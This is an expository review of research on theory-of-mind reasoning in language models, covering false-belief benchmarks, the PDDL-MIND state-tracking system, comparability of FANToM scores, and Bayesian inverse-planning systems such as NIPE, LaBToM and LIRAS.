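# Grounding language models' social reasoning in explicit representations of people's beliefs, goals and traits

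## What it means to ground social reasoning in beliefs, goals and traits

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to other people, and to use these to predict what those people will do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then in children. More recently, computer scientists have asked whether large language models, programs that learn to continue text, have a similar ability. This matters in practice because people now use these programs as tutors, advisers and negotiators, and a tutor that misjudges what a pupil already believes will teach poorly.

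One family of methods gives the model a structured representation of the people in a situation, divided into named parts such as "belief" or "goal" that someone can read and change one at a time. Grounding the model's social reasoning means making its answer or action depend on this representation instead of on the raw text alone.

### Sally, Anne and the vocabulary

The standard illustration is a short story that psychologists call a false-belief test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the listener must say where she will look for it. She will look in the basket, because she did not see the move. To answer correctly, the listener must recognize that Sally believes something untrue. Children usually begin to pass the test at about four. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and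 colleagues, 2023) describes two companion questions that check whether the listener has followed the story: where the marble really is, and where it was at the beginning. A harder version asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. This tests whether the listener understands a second-order belief, which is a belief about what another person believes.

The story also shows what each kind of mental state contributes to a prediction. An observer can predict where Sally will look from her belief, which is what she takes to be the case. Predicting that she will look at all also requires her goal (many papers write "desire"): she wants the marble. An intention is narrower. It is the course of action she has settled on, and an observer who knows it can predict that she will keep walking towards the basket even if Anne calls her name. Beliefs, goals and intentions can all change within a minute. A trait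 is a stable disposition, such as reliability, so it is useful across occasions. If Anne moves things whenever a playmate leaves the room, an observer can expect her to do it again next week, with another toy and another child, without knowing what she believes that day.

Most systems in this field assume the same causal chain, in which perception leads to beliefs, and beliefs and goals together lead to action. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) describes this chain in terms of planning. A goal defines a reward, and a belief is the agent's estimate of a world it can only partly observe. The agent simulates ahead and picks the actions that should bring the most reward, given its beliefs. Hu and Shu's minimum list of components doesn't include traits separately. Traits fit most naturally earlier in the chain, in the goals a person tends to have and what that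 person will put up with to reach them.

### Questions that run forwards and backwards

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, used this chain to generate test questions. Their benchmark, BigToM, starts from a causal template, a story outline with one slot for each link in the chain. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, filled each slot with a sentence. In one story, Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk and believes that it holds oat milk. A coworker then swaps the contents for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not. Everything else stays the same, so the right answer depends on whether she sees it. In control stories, the swap is replaced by an event that doesn't affect the milk, such as a musician starting to play while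 Noor works. The 200 filled templates, with 25 conditions each, produced 5,000 test items.

Forward questions follow the direction of causation. Given what Noor saw, which milk does she believe is in the pitcher? Or, one link further on, what will she do? The question about action leaves the belief unstated, so the solver has to supply it:

P(action | percept, goal) = Σ over beliefs of P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief | percept)

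For each thing Noor might believe, we work out how likely the action would be if she believed it, and weight that by how likely she is to believe it given what she saw.

Backward questions start from the action. Mei, a pearl diver, has spotted an oyster that she believes holds a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, which has no pearl inside, and swims off. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster. The story doesn't say whether she saw the octopus open it. The reader has to infer from the dive that she still expects a pearl, and therefore that she probably missed the octopus. Several later systems use Bayesian inference to handle this problem, in which both what a person perceived and what they believe are unknown.

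The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did much worse on backward questions than on forward ones. Gandhi and colleagues counted a false-belief item as passed only if the model also passed the matching true-belief item. With no worked example in the prompt and the character's starting belief left unstated, GPT-4 passed both versions of 97% of the forward belief questions, 79% of the forward action questions and 40% of the backward questions. People also found the backward questions hard, answering 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions correctly. The scores are three years old and are weak evidence about current models, but the method of varying one link of the chain at a time has lasted.

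### Why researchers wanted explicit structure

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve false-belief tasks, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. In the published version of the study, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes this performance as comparable to that of six-year-old children.

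The result did not hold up well under small changes to the stories. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) edited Kosinski's stories. In one original story, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside, and GPT-3.5 correctly assigned 99% probability to the completion that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. It still assigned 95% to chocolate when Ullman made the bag transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the misleading label herself. Ullman argues that a handful of such failures should outweigh a long run of successes. By analogy, if a machine gets a hundred small products right but fails completely on 213 × 261, he would not give it a mark of 99%, because the failure shows that it never learned to multiply.

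Shapira and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger set of stories. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects, but 0% on versions with transparent containers and 0% on versions where the object sat *on* the containers, in plain view, instead of *in* them. Oddly, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two kinds. Memory may be part of the explanation, since *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that GPT-4's training data probably included the earlier test sets. Shapira and colleagues also point to a habit of ordinary writing, in which people seldom mention a false label unless it is going to fool somebody.

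Gandhi and colleagues object to one part of this. They think a model that fails when a box is transparent has misjudged what the character can see, and that its reasoning from sight to belief may still be sound. They report that GPT-4 makes fewer errors when an extra sentence states that the character can see through the container. Their objection seems fair for transparent containers, but it applies much less to the story in which Sam wrote the label herself.

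Models have since improved. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, find that models trained to reason at length before answering cope better with altered stories, though probably without any new form of reasoning. The debate over transparent containers still shows the problem with a bare answer, because "chocolate" doesn't reveal which step in the reasoning failed. If the model had first written that Sam sees popcorn and that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate, a person or another program could see that the mistake lies in the step from the first statement to the second, and correct it.

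Another reason to use explicit representations is that written stories report the salient events but leave out most mental states, and often have a narrator who knows everything. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model given such text has to reconstruct what each character could perceive, and that it does this better with a format made for the purpose. They also wanted a format that people can audit directly, unlike the numbers inside a neural network.

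Hu and Shu proposed combining three kinds of model that had mostly developed separately. A language model predicts the next word, a world model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action, and an agent model contains the goal, beliefs and planning described above. In their scheme, the world and agent models set the structure of the reasoning, and the language model does the computation within that structure. Understanding another person then requires a model of that person's agent model. In their position paper, they hypothesize that this approach would improve social reasoning.

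The more recent proposal comes from cognitive science. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (September 2026), Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues suggest that a theory of mind, whether an adult's, a child's or a machine's, is best understood as a small, specialised programming language. Their example is memo, a working language with words such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". Suppose Ali is picking a bar after work, and he likes quality but dislikes walking. In memo, he chooses bar b with probability proportional to exp(quality(b) − distance(b)). If there are only two bars, and quality minus distance is 2 for one and 0 for the other, he chooses the better one about 88% of the time.

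Zoe now wants to meet Ali but does not know which bar he is in. A careless programmer might make her choice depend on Ali's actual location. An ordinary probabilistic programming language will run that program and predict with near certainty that they meet, as if Zoe knew where he was. Memo rejects the program because its grammar enforces the principle behind the Sally-Anne test, that people act on their beliefs and not on the facts. The same few words also combine to describe any number of people and any depth of "Zoe thinks that Ali thinks", which a single fixed causal diagram cannot do. Whether such a grammar helps a language model reason better is a separate, empirical question.

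### Three claims and four checks

When a model scores higher with a structured representation than without one, the difference is evidence that its answers have improved, but not that the representation explains those answers or that editing it would steer what the model does.

In their reading tests, Zhou and colleagues gave the answering model the original story with the structured version attached. Higher accuracy in this setup is a real gain, but the model may still have drawn its answer from the story, with the structured version only directing it to the relevant sentences. Saying that the representation explains the answer is a claim about faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason actually produced the answer. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that computes its answers only from a table of beliefs is faithful by construction but will be wrong whenever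 the table is wrong. Nor does a change in a model's behaviour after an edit show that the edit altered the intended belief, because it may have made the model more cautious in general.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman make a related distinction between matching people's behaviour on a test and matching the computation behind it. They illustrate it with the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a red dot on its own forehead gets credit for recognising its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm whenever it sees a red dot, but this would teach us nothing about self-recognition.

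What would count as better reasoning, then, and not just better output? Four checks help, and Noor's pitcher will do for all of them.

The intermediate states should be correct. If Noor missed the swap, the record should show that the pitcher holds almond milk, that she did not see the swap, and that she believes the pitcher holds oat milk. A system that overlooked the swap would also answer "oat milk" and be right by accident, so Gandhi and colleagues also required success on the paired true-belief story.

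The answer should change when someone edits those states. If someone edits the record so that Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk, and changes nothing else, the prediction of what she will do should change, but the answer to what is really in the pitcher should not. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit, and it is the most informative of the four because it also bears on the claims about explanation and steering.

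The gain should persist when the problems are altered. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on some tasks a model can score 99% through spurious cues alone. Gandhi and colleagues had a similar worry about their own benchmark. Giving models one worked example with its reasoning written out raised scores in every condition, but a model could solve most items by copying the pattern of that reasoning.

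Finally, grounding should improve a model's actions as well as its answers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite work from 2023 in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track people's beliefs but struggled to choose suitable actions based on them. If an assistant working beside Noor can report her mistaken belief when asked but still lets her serve almond milk to the customer, its theory of mind is of little use.

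### The tests

A few benchmarks recur in this literature. In all but the last one below, the model reads or watches as an outsider and then answers questions.

- ToMi (2019) consists of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories in which people come and go and objects move. ParaToMi (2023) rewords them in more varied language.
- HiToM (2023) extends ToMi to beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, and adds chatting and deception between the characters.
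- FANToM (2023) uses group conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss what the others heard.
- MMToM-QA (2024) has questions about the goals and beliefs of a person searching for objects at home, with the evidence in video and text.
- MuMa-ToM (2024) uses video and text of several people interacting in a household, with questions about their goals, their beliefs and their beliefs about one another's goals.
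- SOTOPIA (2024) gives the model a character with a social goal to pursue over a conversation of many turns, and the score depends on how the model behaves in it.

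## Separating story reading, state tracking and belief reasoning

When a model gives a wrong answer about what somebody believes, it may have made the mistake before it began reasoning about beliefs. It may have misread the story and missed, for example, that Anne was still in the room when Sally spoke. It may have read every sentence correctly but lost track of where things were after a dozen moves. Or it may have had all the facts right but drawn the wrong conclusion about what someone who saw only some of them would think. Newer benchmarks have longer stories with more people and more dialogue, which makes all three mistakes more likely, and readers can't tell from a final score which ones a model made.

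Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, built a system called PDDL-MIND to locate the errors. They relieved the language model of one task at a time and measured how much its score rose. They conclude that models lose points on the harder benchmarks mostly because of poor reading and record-keeping, and that reasoning about beliefs accounts for a much smaller part of the gap between models and people. Their experiments support some of this, but how much depends largely on whether a list of what each person has seen counts as record-keeping or as theory of mind.

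### One action in a planning language

Engineers normally use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), introduced in 1998, to describe a problem to a program that searches for a plan. A domain file defines what kinds of things exist, what can be true of them and what each action does. A problem file lists the particular things in one situation and their initial state.

Take the action "open" in the domain that Yi and colleagues wrote. It has slots for a person, a container and a location. Its preconditions are that the person is at the location and that the container is there too. Its effects are that the container is now open and that the person has seen every object in it. Suppose Karen is in the kitchen, where a microwave holds a bag of chips. Opening the microwave is then legal, and it adds two facts to the record: the microwave is open, and Karen has seen the chips. If Karen is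 in the bathroom, the preconditions fail and the record stays as it was. In general, if s is the set of facts that currently hold and a is the next action,

new state = s with the effects of a applied, if the preconditions of a hold in s; otherwise s.

PDDL-MIND doesn't search for a plan. The program replays the story's actions through these rules, one after another.

### From the story to a checked record

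The domain has four types of thing (people, places, objects and utterances) and seven actions. Five actions are physical: move, open, close, grab and drop. The other two involve speech and appear as "ask" and "tell" in the paper's main text but as "tell" and "hear" in the full listing.

The language model runs three times on each question. It first turns the opening description into a problem file listing the people, the objects and their positions. It then turns the rest of the story into a list of candidate actions. The program executes this list, skipping any action whose preconditions fail. Finally, the model receives the checked sequence, along with each person's location, the objects they have seen so far and the utterances they have heard, and reasons step by step to an answer.

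In one MMToM-QA story, Karen walks to the fridge, opens and closes it, and then opens and closes the microwave. The parser produced five actions, starting with a move from the kitchen to the fridge. The program dropped that move, presumably because a fridge is an object and not a place, which left four actions in the checked record but did no harm.

A similar error spoiled the record of another story, in which David walks to the fourth kitchen cabinet, opens it, closes it and is about to open the third. This time the parser had listed the fourth cabinet as a location in the starting state. The rules therefore allowed David to move from the kitchen to the cabinet, but once he had left the kitchen he could not open a cabinet in it, so the record stopped there. The model then had to infer David's goal from a record in which he had seen no cabinets at all. Yi and colleagues call the record "verified",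 which means only that its steps obey the rules. The program cannot check the record against the story because it has no access to the story.

### How much each stage contributed

Yi and colleagues ran two weakened versions of the system with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from 2024. In the version without verification, the model gets the parsed events but no record of the states they lead to. In the version without a predefined domain, the model must write the rules itself before parsing anything. The table also includes their results for plain chain of thought, in which the model reasons in words before answering, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. All figures are percentages.

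| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o, no predefined domain | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o, no verification | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o, full method | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | 69.4 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full method | 90.9 | 88.6 | 79.3 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

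Executing the actions adds 10.9, 9.2 and 5.3 points over parsing alone. This is the paper's cleanest comparison because both versions have the same rules and make the same three calls to the model. It shows that GPT-4o, even when given a correct list of events, still makes mistakes in tracking their consequences.

The step from plain chain of thought to parsed events is larger on every benchmark, at 16.0, 37.8 and 29.4 points. If the two steps measure what they are supposed to, GPT-4o had more trouble turning prose into a list of events than tracking the consequences. This comparison is less clean, though, because a fixed vocabulary of seven actions also shows the model which details matter, which helps it in ways beyond reading accurately.

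More surprisingly, the gains on MMToM-QA came mostly from questions about goals. GPT-4o rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on goals but only from 85.3% to 91.0% on beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 51.5% to 89.0% on goals and gained nothing on beliefs (93.3% before, 92.7% after). The checked record probably helps with goals because it lists what the person has seen at each step, and someone who opens a container, sees an object and leaves it there probably isn't looking for that object. These results are the best support for Yi and colleagues' view, because they suggest that the models could often infer goals once somebody had assembled the facts.

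Stronger models can also do some of the state tracking without a program. Discrete World Models, a prompting method from 2024, splits a story into pieces and asks the language model to describe the state after each one. On MuMa-ToM it scored 63.2% with GPT-4o but 86.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 2.5 points below PDDL-MIND. On MMToM-QA, however, it scored only 66.6%, against 90.9% for PDDL-MIND. Yi and colleagues report no results for models released in 2026, which may well benefit less from using an outside program to track state.

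### Reading the FANToM column

Different papers have used the name FANToM for different measures, so the scores need a closer look. In one of the benchmark's conversations, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda has a golden retriever. The questions include what breed Kailey would think the dog is, who in the group knows the answer, and whether David knows it. Six types of question cover the same piece of information, in free-response, multiple-choice, list and yes/no form.

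In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) report a score for each question type and a strict score, which gives credit only when the model answers every type correctly for the same piece of information. When they compare models with people, they leave the free-response question out of the strict score. The strict score can be far lower than the scores for individual types. With chain of thought, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 80.6% of the multiple-choice belief questions right, and 51.1% and 63.6% on the two list types, but its strict score was 26.6%.

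Yi and colleagues list average and strict scores in the same column. Their own 80.0 is an average over questions, while the 49.1 for S3AP, the structured format of Zhou and colleagues, and the 54.7 for Thought Tracing are strict scores. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested Thought Tracing on the same sort of conversations in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. If a system answered each of five questions correctly 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real errors tend to cluster, so PDDL-MIND's strict score could be well above that, but Yi and colleagues discuss the strict measure without reporting a score on it. The table therefore can't show that PDDL-MIND beats S3AP or Thought Tracing on FANToM.

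Yi and colleagues describe the human score of 87.5% as a per-question average and add that people do noticeably worse on the strict measure, but in the original results 87.5% is the strict score. People scored 93.8%, 90.6% and 90.6% on the three types of question they answered, an average of about 92%. PDDL-MIND is therefore roughly 12 points below people, rather than 7.5. The human sample was also small, with 11 students answering 32 sets of questions.

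The 55.3% that Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *EnigmaToM* is a plain average, so it looks closer to Yi and colleagues' measure. But Xu and colleagues also ran Discrete World Models with GPT-4o on FANToM and got 46.5%, where Yi and colleagues got 70.9%. The chain-of-thought baselines differ even more. Yi and colleagues report 27.1% for GPT-4o on questions about who has access to a piece of information, while the Thought Tracing experiments gave 71.2% for the same model on a stricter version of the measure. The papers use different prompts, answer formats and samples of conversations, and the resulting gaps are as large as the effects researchers want to measure.

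The PDDL-MIND paper reports GPT-4o's full FANToM score as 80.0 in one table and 78.5 in another, which gives 80.0 as Kimi K2's score. MMToM-QA scores are not strictly comparable across papers, because Zhou and colleagues used 302 of the 600 questions, while the Thought Tracing experiments used 200, with the rooms and objects renamed as letters. The comparisons among Yi and colleagues' own versions of PDDL-MIND are therefore much more reliable than the ranking against other people's systems.

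### The errors that remained

Yi and colleagues read 40 failures of the full GPT-4o system, 20 from MMToM-QA and 20 from MuMa-ToM. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 of them. In the other 27, it was correct, but the model reasoned badly about beliefs or about what would have happened otherwise. The full system gets about 12% of questions wrong on these two benchmarks, so Yi and colleagues estimate that it would still get about 8% wrong even with perfect parsing and tracking. Zhou and colleagues, who used a looser format and no executor, traced most of the S3AP errors they sampled to parsing.

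With only 40 cases, the true share of reasoning errors could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four fifths. Parsing and tracking errors are counted together, so the sample doesn't show which is more common. None of the 40 cases comes from FANToM, where the system makes the most mistakes.

Karen's story is one of the 27. The record correctly shows that she saw the chips in the microwave and closed the door, leaving them inside. The question is whether she has been trying to get chips or a remote control. GPT-4o wrote that leaving the chips suggested she wanted something else, but then wrote that she had done nothing related to a remote control, and wrongly answered "chips". A better record would not have prevented this error, because GPT-4o already had the relevant fact and had drawn the relevant inference from it.

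### Who worked out what Karen saw?

The record lists what each person has seen and heard, as well as physical facts such as where Karen is and what is in the microwave. This complicates the conclusion that these benchmarks mostly test record-keeping, because the program has already worked out perception, the first step in the causal chain from perception to belief to action. The model still has to work out the beliefs and actions that follow.

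For some questions, a correct list of what each person heard leaves very little reasoning to do. FANToM describes all of its questions as coming down to who is aware of the information, which such a list nearly answers. Without the list, a language model may wrongly assume that Kailey knows about the retriever, confusing its own knowledge with hers. False-belief tests were designed to catch this mistake, and calling it a failure of state tracking makes it sound less serious than it is.

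Researchers disagree about where belief reasoning begins. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) treats working out who perceived what as a precursor to theory of mind, which supports Yi and colleagues' position. Xu and colleagues say their system's filter, which removes events a character did not witness, takes over much of the theory-of-mind reasoning. Ullman's dispute with Gandhi and colleagues over transparent containers depended on the same question.

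A good reply to this objection is that a rule such as "everyone present hears what is said" is mechanical, and a door sensor and a microphone could apply it. Kim and colleagues' own criterion for FANToM was that a simpler process should not be enough to succeed. If looking up who was in the room in a log can answer most of the questions, the benchmark is a weak test of anything deeper, whatever we call the log. That seems right as a criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't follow that a model which fails them reasons soundly about beliefs and fails only at keeping the log.

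An experiment could settle part of this by having the program supply only the physical facts at each step and leaving the model to work out who had seen and heard what. Yi and colleagues don't report such a version. The nearest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, whose system gives the answering model extra details about the condition of important objects after each event, as well as the filter for unwitnessed events. On HiToM, GPT-4o scored 52.1% with no help, 75.1% with the filter alone and 44.2% with the object details alone. The corresponding scores on ToMi were 76.7%, 81.1% and 67.4%. Help with perspective therefore raised accuracy on both benchmarks, while extra information about the world lowered it. However, a language model wrote the object details and got some of them wrong, so this isn't a fair test of a perfect physical record.

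PDDL-MIND leaves other parts of theory of mind to the model. Its domain has no entry for what a person believes or wants, so the model must infer both from the lists. The domain also does not record that one person saw another person see something, and second-order questions depend on this information.

### Rules written for the tests

Yi and colleagues wrote the domain by hand after studying examples from these benchmarks. They left those examples out of the test, which guards against memorised answers, but their rules may still fit this kind of story unusually well. They acknowledge that the gains may reflect this fit rather than a general improvement in theory of mind.

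When GPT-4o had to write its own rules, it scored 13.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points below the full method. It also did slightly worse than the version that had the hand-written rules but never executed them, though the difference on MuMa-ToM was only 0.7 points. Yi and colleagues treat this as a separate weakness, in that the model can sort events into categories defined by someone else but is less reliable at deciding what the categories are and what each event changes. Separating this weakness from belief reasoning makes sense for their purpose, but it is probably the main obstacle to using such a system outside a benchmark, since real situations come without a domain file.

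The published rules have gaps even for the kinds of story they were written for. FANToM is about people who leave and rejoin a conversation, but the rules have no separate action for leaving one, and a note restricts "move" to physical movement. This may partly explain why GPT-4o scored lower on questions about access to information with PDDL-MIND (72.9%) than with Discrete World Models (78.5%). The listed rules also update what a person has seen only through that person's own actions, so no rule records that a bystander watched Anne move the marble. However, a small simulator running beside the PDDL rules handles some effects, including who hears an utterance.

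Other verbs would need a different kind of rule. Yi and colleagues give the example of "hide", where the right update may depend on how much the person minds being found out. A reaction may also depend on professional norms or local customs that the story never mentions. Yi and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should vary what the same verb does between stories and keep only questions that models still get wrong even with a correct record.

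The altered stories from 2023 show how much depends on details like these. PDDL-MIND's domain file happens to include a note that covers the versions with an object *on* a container instead of *in* it. The note tells the parser to treat an object on top of another as sharing its location. But the file has no property for transparency. Unless the parser worked around the rules, the record would show that Sam, standing in front of a clear bag of popcorn, had not seen the popcorn until she opened the bag.

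## Inferring goals and beliefs from people's actions

PDDL-MIND relies on the language model to infer what people want and believe, which is the step GPT-4o got wrong with Karen and her bag of chips. Bayesian inverse planning instead calculates which goals and beliefs best explain a person's actions. An ordinary planner works out what to do given a goal and some beliefs. Inverse planning takes each combination of goal and beliefs a person might have, calculates how likely that person would then be to act as they did, and gives more weight to the combinations that make those actions likely.

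Cognitive scientists developed the method as a theory of how people understand one another. They tested it in small artificial worlds, where they could list every goal, belief and action by hand. Language models have made it possible to apply the method to ordinary text. Some systems use the language model only to translate the text into symbols, and a planner computes the probabilities. Others also use the language model to estimate the probabilities.

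### Mary opens the cupboard

The calculation rests on Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the combination of goal and belief seemed before the person acted. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable the actions would be if the person had that goal and belief. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, we multiply the prior by the likelihood for every combination, then divide each product by the total of all the products so that the results sum to 1.

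Suppose Mary walks into the kitchen and opens the cupboard. She wants either biscuits or milk, with probability 0.5 each. She knows the milk is in the fridge. She believes either that the biscuits are in the cupboard or that they are in the fridge, with probability 0.5 each. If she wants biscuits and believes they are in the cupboard, she opens the cupboard with probability 0.9. In every other case, she opens it with probability 0.1.

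| Mary wants | She believes the biscuits are in | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biscuits | the cupboard | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| biscuits | the fridge | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| milk | either | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.167 |

Now suppose we also know that Mary's brother told her this morning that he had moved the biscuits to the fridge. She may have forgotten, so we set the probability that she believes they are in the cupboard to 0.1 and keep everything else the same. The products become 0.045, 0.045 and 0.05, and the posteriors become 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36. Biscuits are still the more likely goal overall, but their probability has dropped from 0.83 to 0.64, and milk is now the most probable single explanation.

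Mary did the same thing both times, and we began with the same view of what she wanted. Only our estimate of one of her beliefs was different. The method infers goals and beliefs together because an observer who settled on a goal before working out the beliefs would have had no reason to treat the two cases differently.

### How rational is roughly rational?

The figures 0.9 and 0.1 need a source. Most systems use a softmax rule, which economists and psychologists also call Boltzmann rationality:

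P(action | goal, belief) = exp(β × Q(action)) / Σ over available actions of exp(β × Q(action))

Q(action) is the value of starting with that action. It is usually the negative of the total effort required by the easiest plan that begins with the action and, given the person's beliefs about the world, reaches the goal. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If Mary can only open the cupboard or the fridge, and choosing the wrong door takes one extra unit of effort, then β = 2.2 gives the right door a probability of 0.9.

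A lower β makes actions less informative. At β = 1, Mary opens the right door with probability 0.73, and the posterior for "wants biscuits, believes they are in the cupboard" falls from 0.75 to 0.48 in the original example. At β = 0, she opens doors at random, so we learn nothing from the open cupboard and the posterior stays at the prior of 0.25.

### Systems in which a planner computes the probabilities

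*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins et al., 2023) tested the approach on written descriptions of a game show. A contestant tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy on an obstacle course with locked doors and scattered keys. After reading about the contestant's first few actions, people rated how likely each trophy was to be the goal. NIPE produces its own ratings in four steps.

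1. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code, guided by two or three example translations. The system throws away code that does not run.
2. A program draws a map that fits the description, and PDDL, the planning language that PDDL-MIND uses, holds the rules about keys and doors.
3. A search algorithm finds the cheapest route to each trophy from each point on the contestant's path.
4. The softmax rule turns those costs into likelihoods, and Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into a posterior over the trophies.

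In one description, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south and the bronze is five steps south. NIPE's prior gives each trophy a probability inversely proportional to its distance from Alice, so gold starts at 48%, silver at 32% and bronze at 19%. Alice then walks four steps south. She ends one step from both the silver and the bronze, so her final position doesn't indicate which of the two she wants. Her path suggests bronze, because the fourth step took her past the silver and would have been a mistake if she wanted it. NIPE and the human raters favoured bronze, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver.

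Across 18 descriptions and 46 participants, NIPE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.927 with people's average ratings. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 0.658 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.100. GPT-3.5 could hardly do the task alone, but it translated the descriptions well enough for a planner to do it. GPT-4 matched people fairly well on simple courses but hardly at all when a key opened only doors of a *different* colour. The comparison probably overstates NIPE's advantage, because neither language model was prompted to reason step by step.

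NIPE infers only goals. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) adds beliefs by hiding the keys in closed boxes. The player knows what each box contains, but the viewers do not. If she needs a blue key and walks past box 1, viewers can infer that she doesn't believe it holds one. The system starts with a weighted hypothesis for every combination of goal and box contents. After each step, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by how likely that step would be if the hypothesis were true. Its inferences correlated with the ratings of 100 participants at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. For a weakened version, which assumed that players move straight towards the gem they want and never detour for a key, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.04.

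Real people are often unsure themselves. LaBToM, the system in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), models players who don't know where the keys are. Each of its hypotheses about what a player believes is a set of probabilities, such as a two-thirds chance that the keys are in box 1 and a one-third chance that they are in box 2. This separates the player's uncertainty from the system's uncertainty about what the player believes, so LaBToM can assign a high probability to a player being unsure.

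Participants watched animations of the puzzle and described the player's beliefs in their own words, producing 469 sentences such as "The player believes box 1 may contain a blue key or a red key". A small Llama model translated these into a formal language in which "might" means that the player gives something a probability of at least 0.20, "believes" at least 0.75 and "must" at least 0.95. When a grammar restricted the model to legal formulas, 91% of the translations had the right meaning, compared with 69% without it.

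In one scenario, the player first walks away from box 3, and both people and LaBToM give a higher rating to the statement that she believes box 3 is empty. She then opens box 2, finds nothing and turns back towards box 3. Ratings for the statement that she believes box 3 is empty now fall. Ratings for the statement that she *initially* believed this fall less sharply, because she may have been sure of it then or may only have thought that box 2 was a better one to try first. Both people and LaBToM now give a high rating to the statement that she thinks a red key is more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1.

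A separate group of about 200 participants rated a selection of the sentences. LaBToM's correlation with their average ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the best GPT-4o setup, which received images, a written narrative and people's ratings of the other sentences about the same scenario. GPT-4o gave high ratings to many statements that people thought unlikely. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version of LaBToM whose players always know where the keys are. For a version whose players cannot plan to fetch a key, it was 0.58 for statements about current beliefs but only 0.07 for statements about what the player had believed at the start.

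NIPE and LaBToM relied on rules or example translations that researchers had written for one type of puzzle. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, introduced LIRAS, which gives more of this work to the language model. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the experiment's instructions and writes the PDDL rules. It also writes a description of the person, including what they might want or believe, what they can see and how much effort their actions might take. It leaves out beliefs if the person can see everything. It then reads each picture one grid square at a time, and a Bayesian program infers the person's goals and any beliefs from their actions.

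The researchers tested LIRAS on several puzzles. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck. In another, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The others involve keys and gems, with rules that vary between versions. The table shows correlations with average human judgements for LIRAS, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and a version of LIRAS in which Gemini answers from the same symbolic description without the Bayesian program. The last column gives the correlation between judgements from two halves of the participants, where the researchers had the data.

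| | LIRAS | o3 | LIRAS without Bayesian program | Half of the people against the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 | |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 | |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 | |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 | |
| Keys: standard rules | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Keys: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
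| Keys: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Keys: different-coloured keys | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Keys: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

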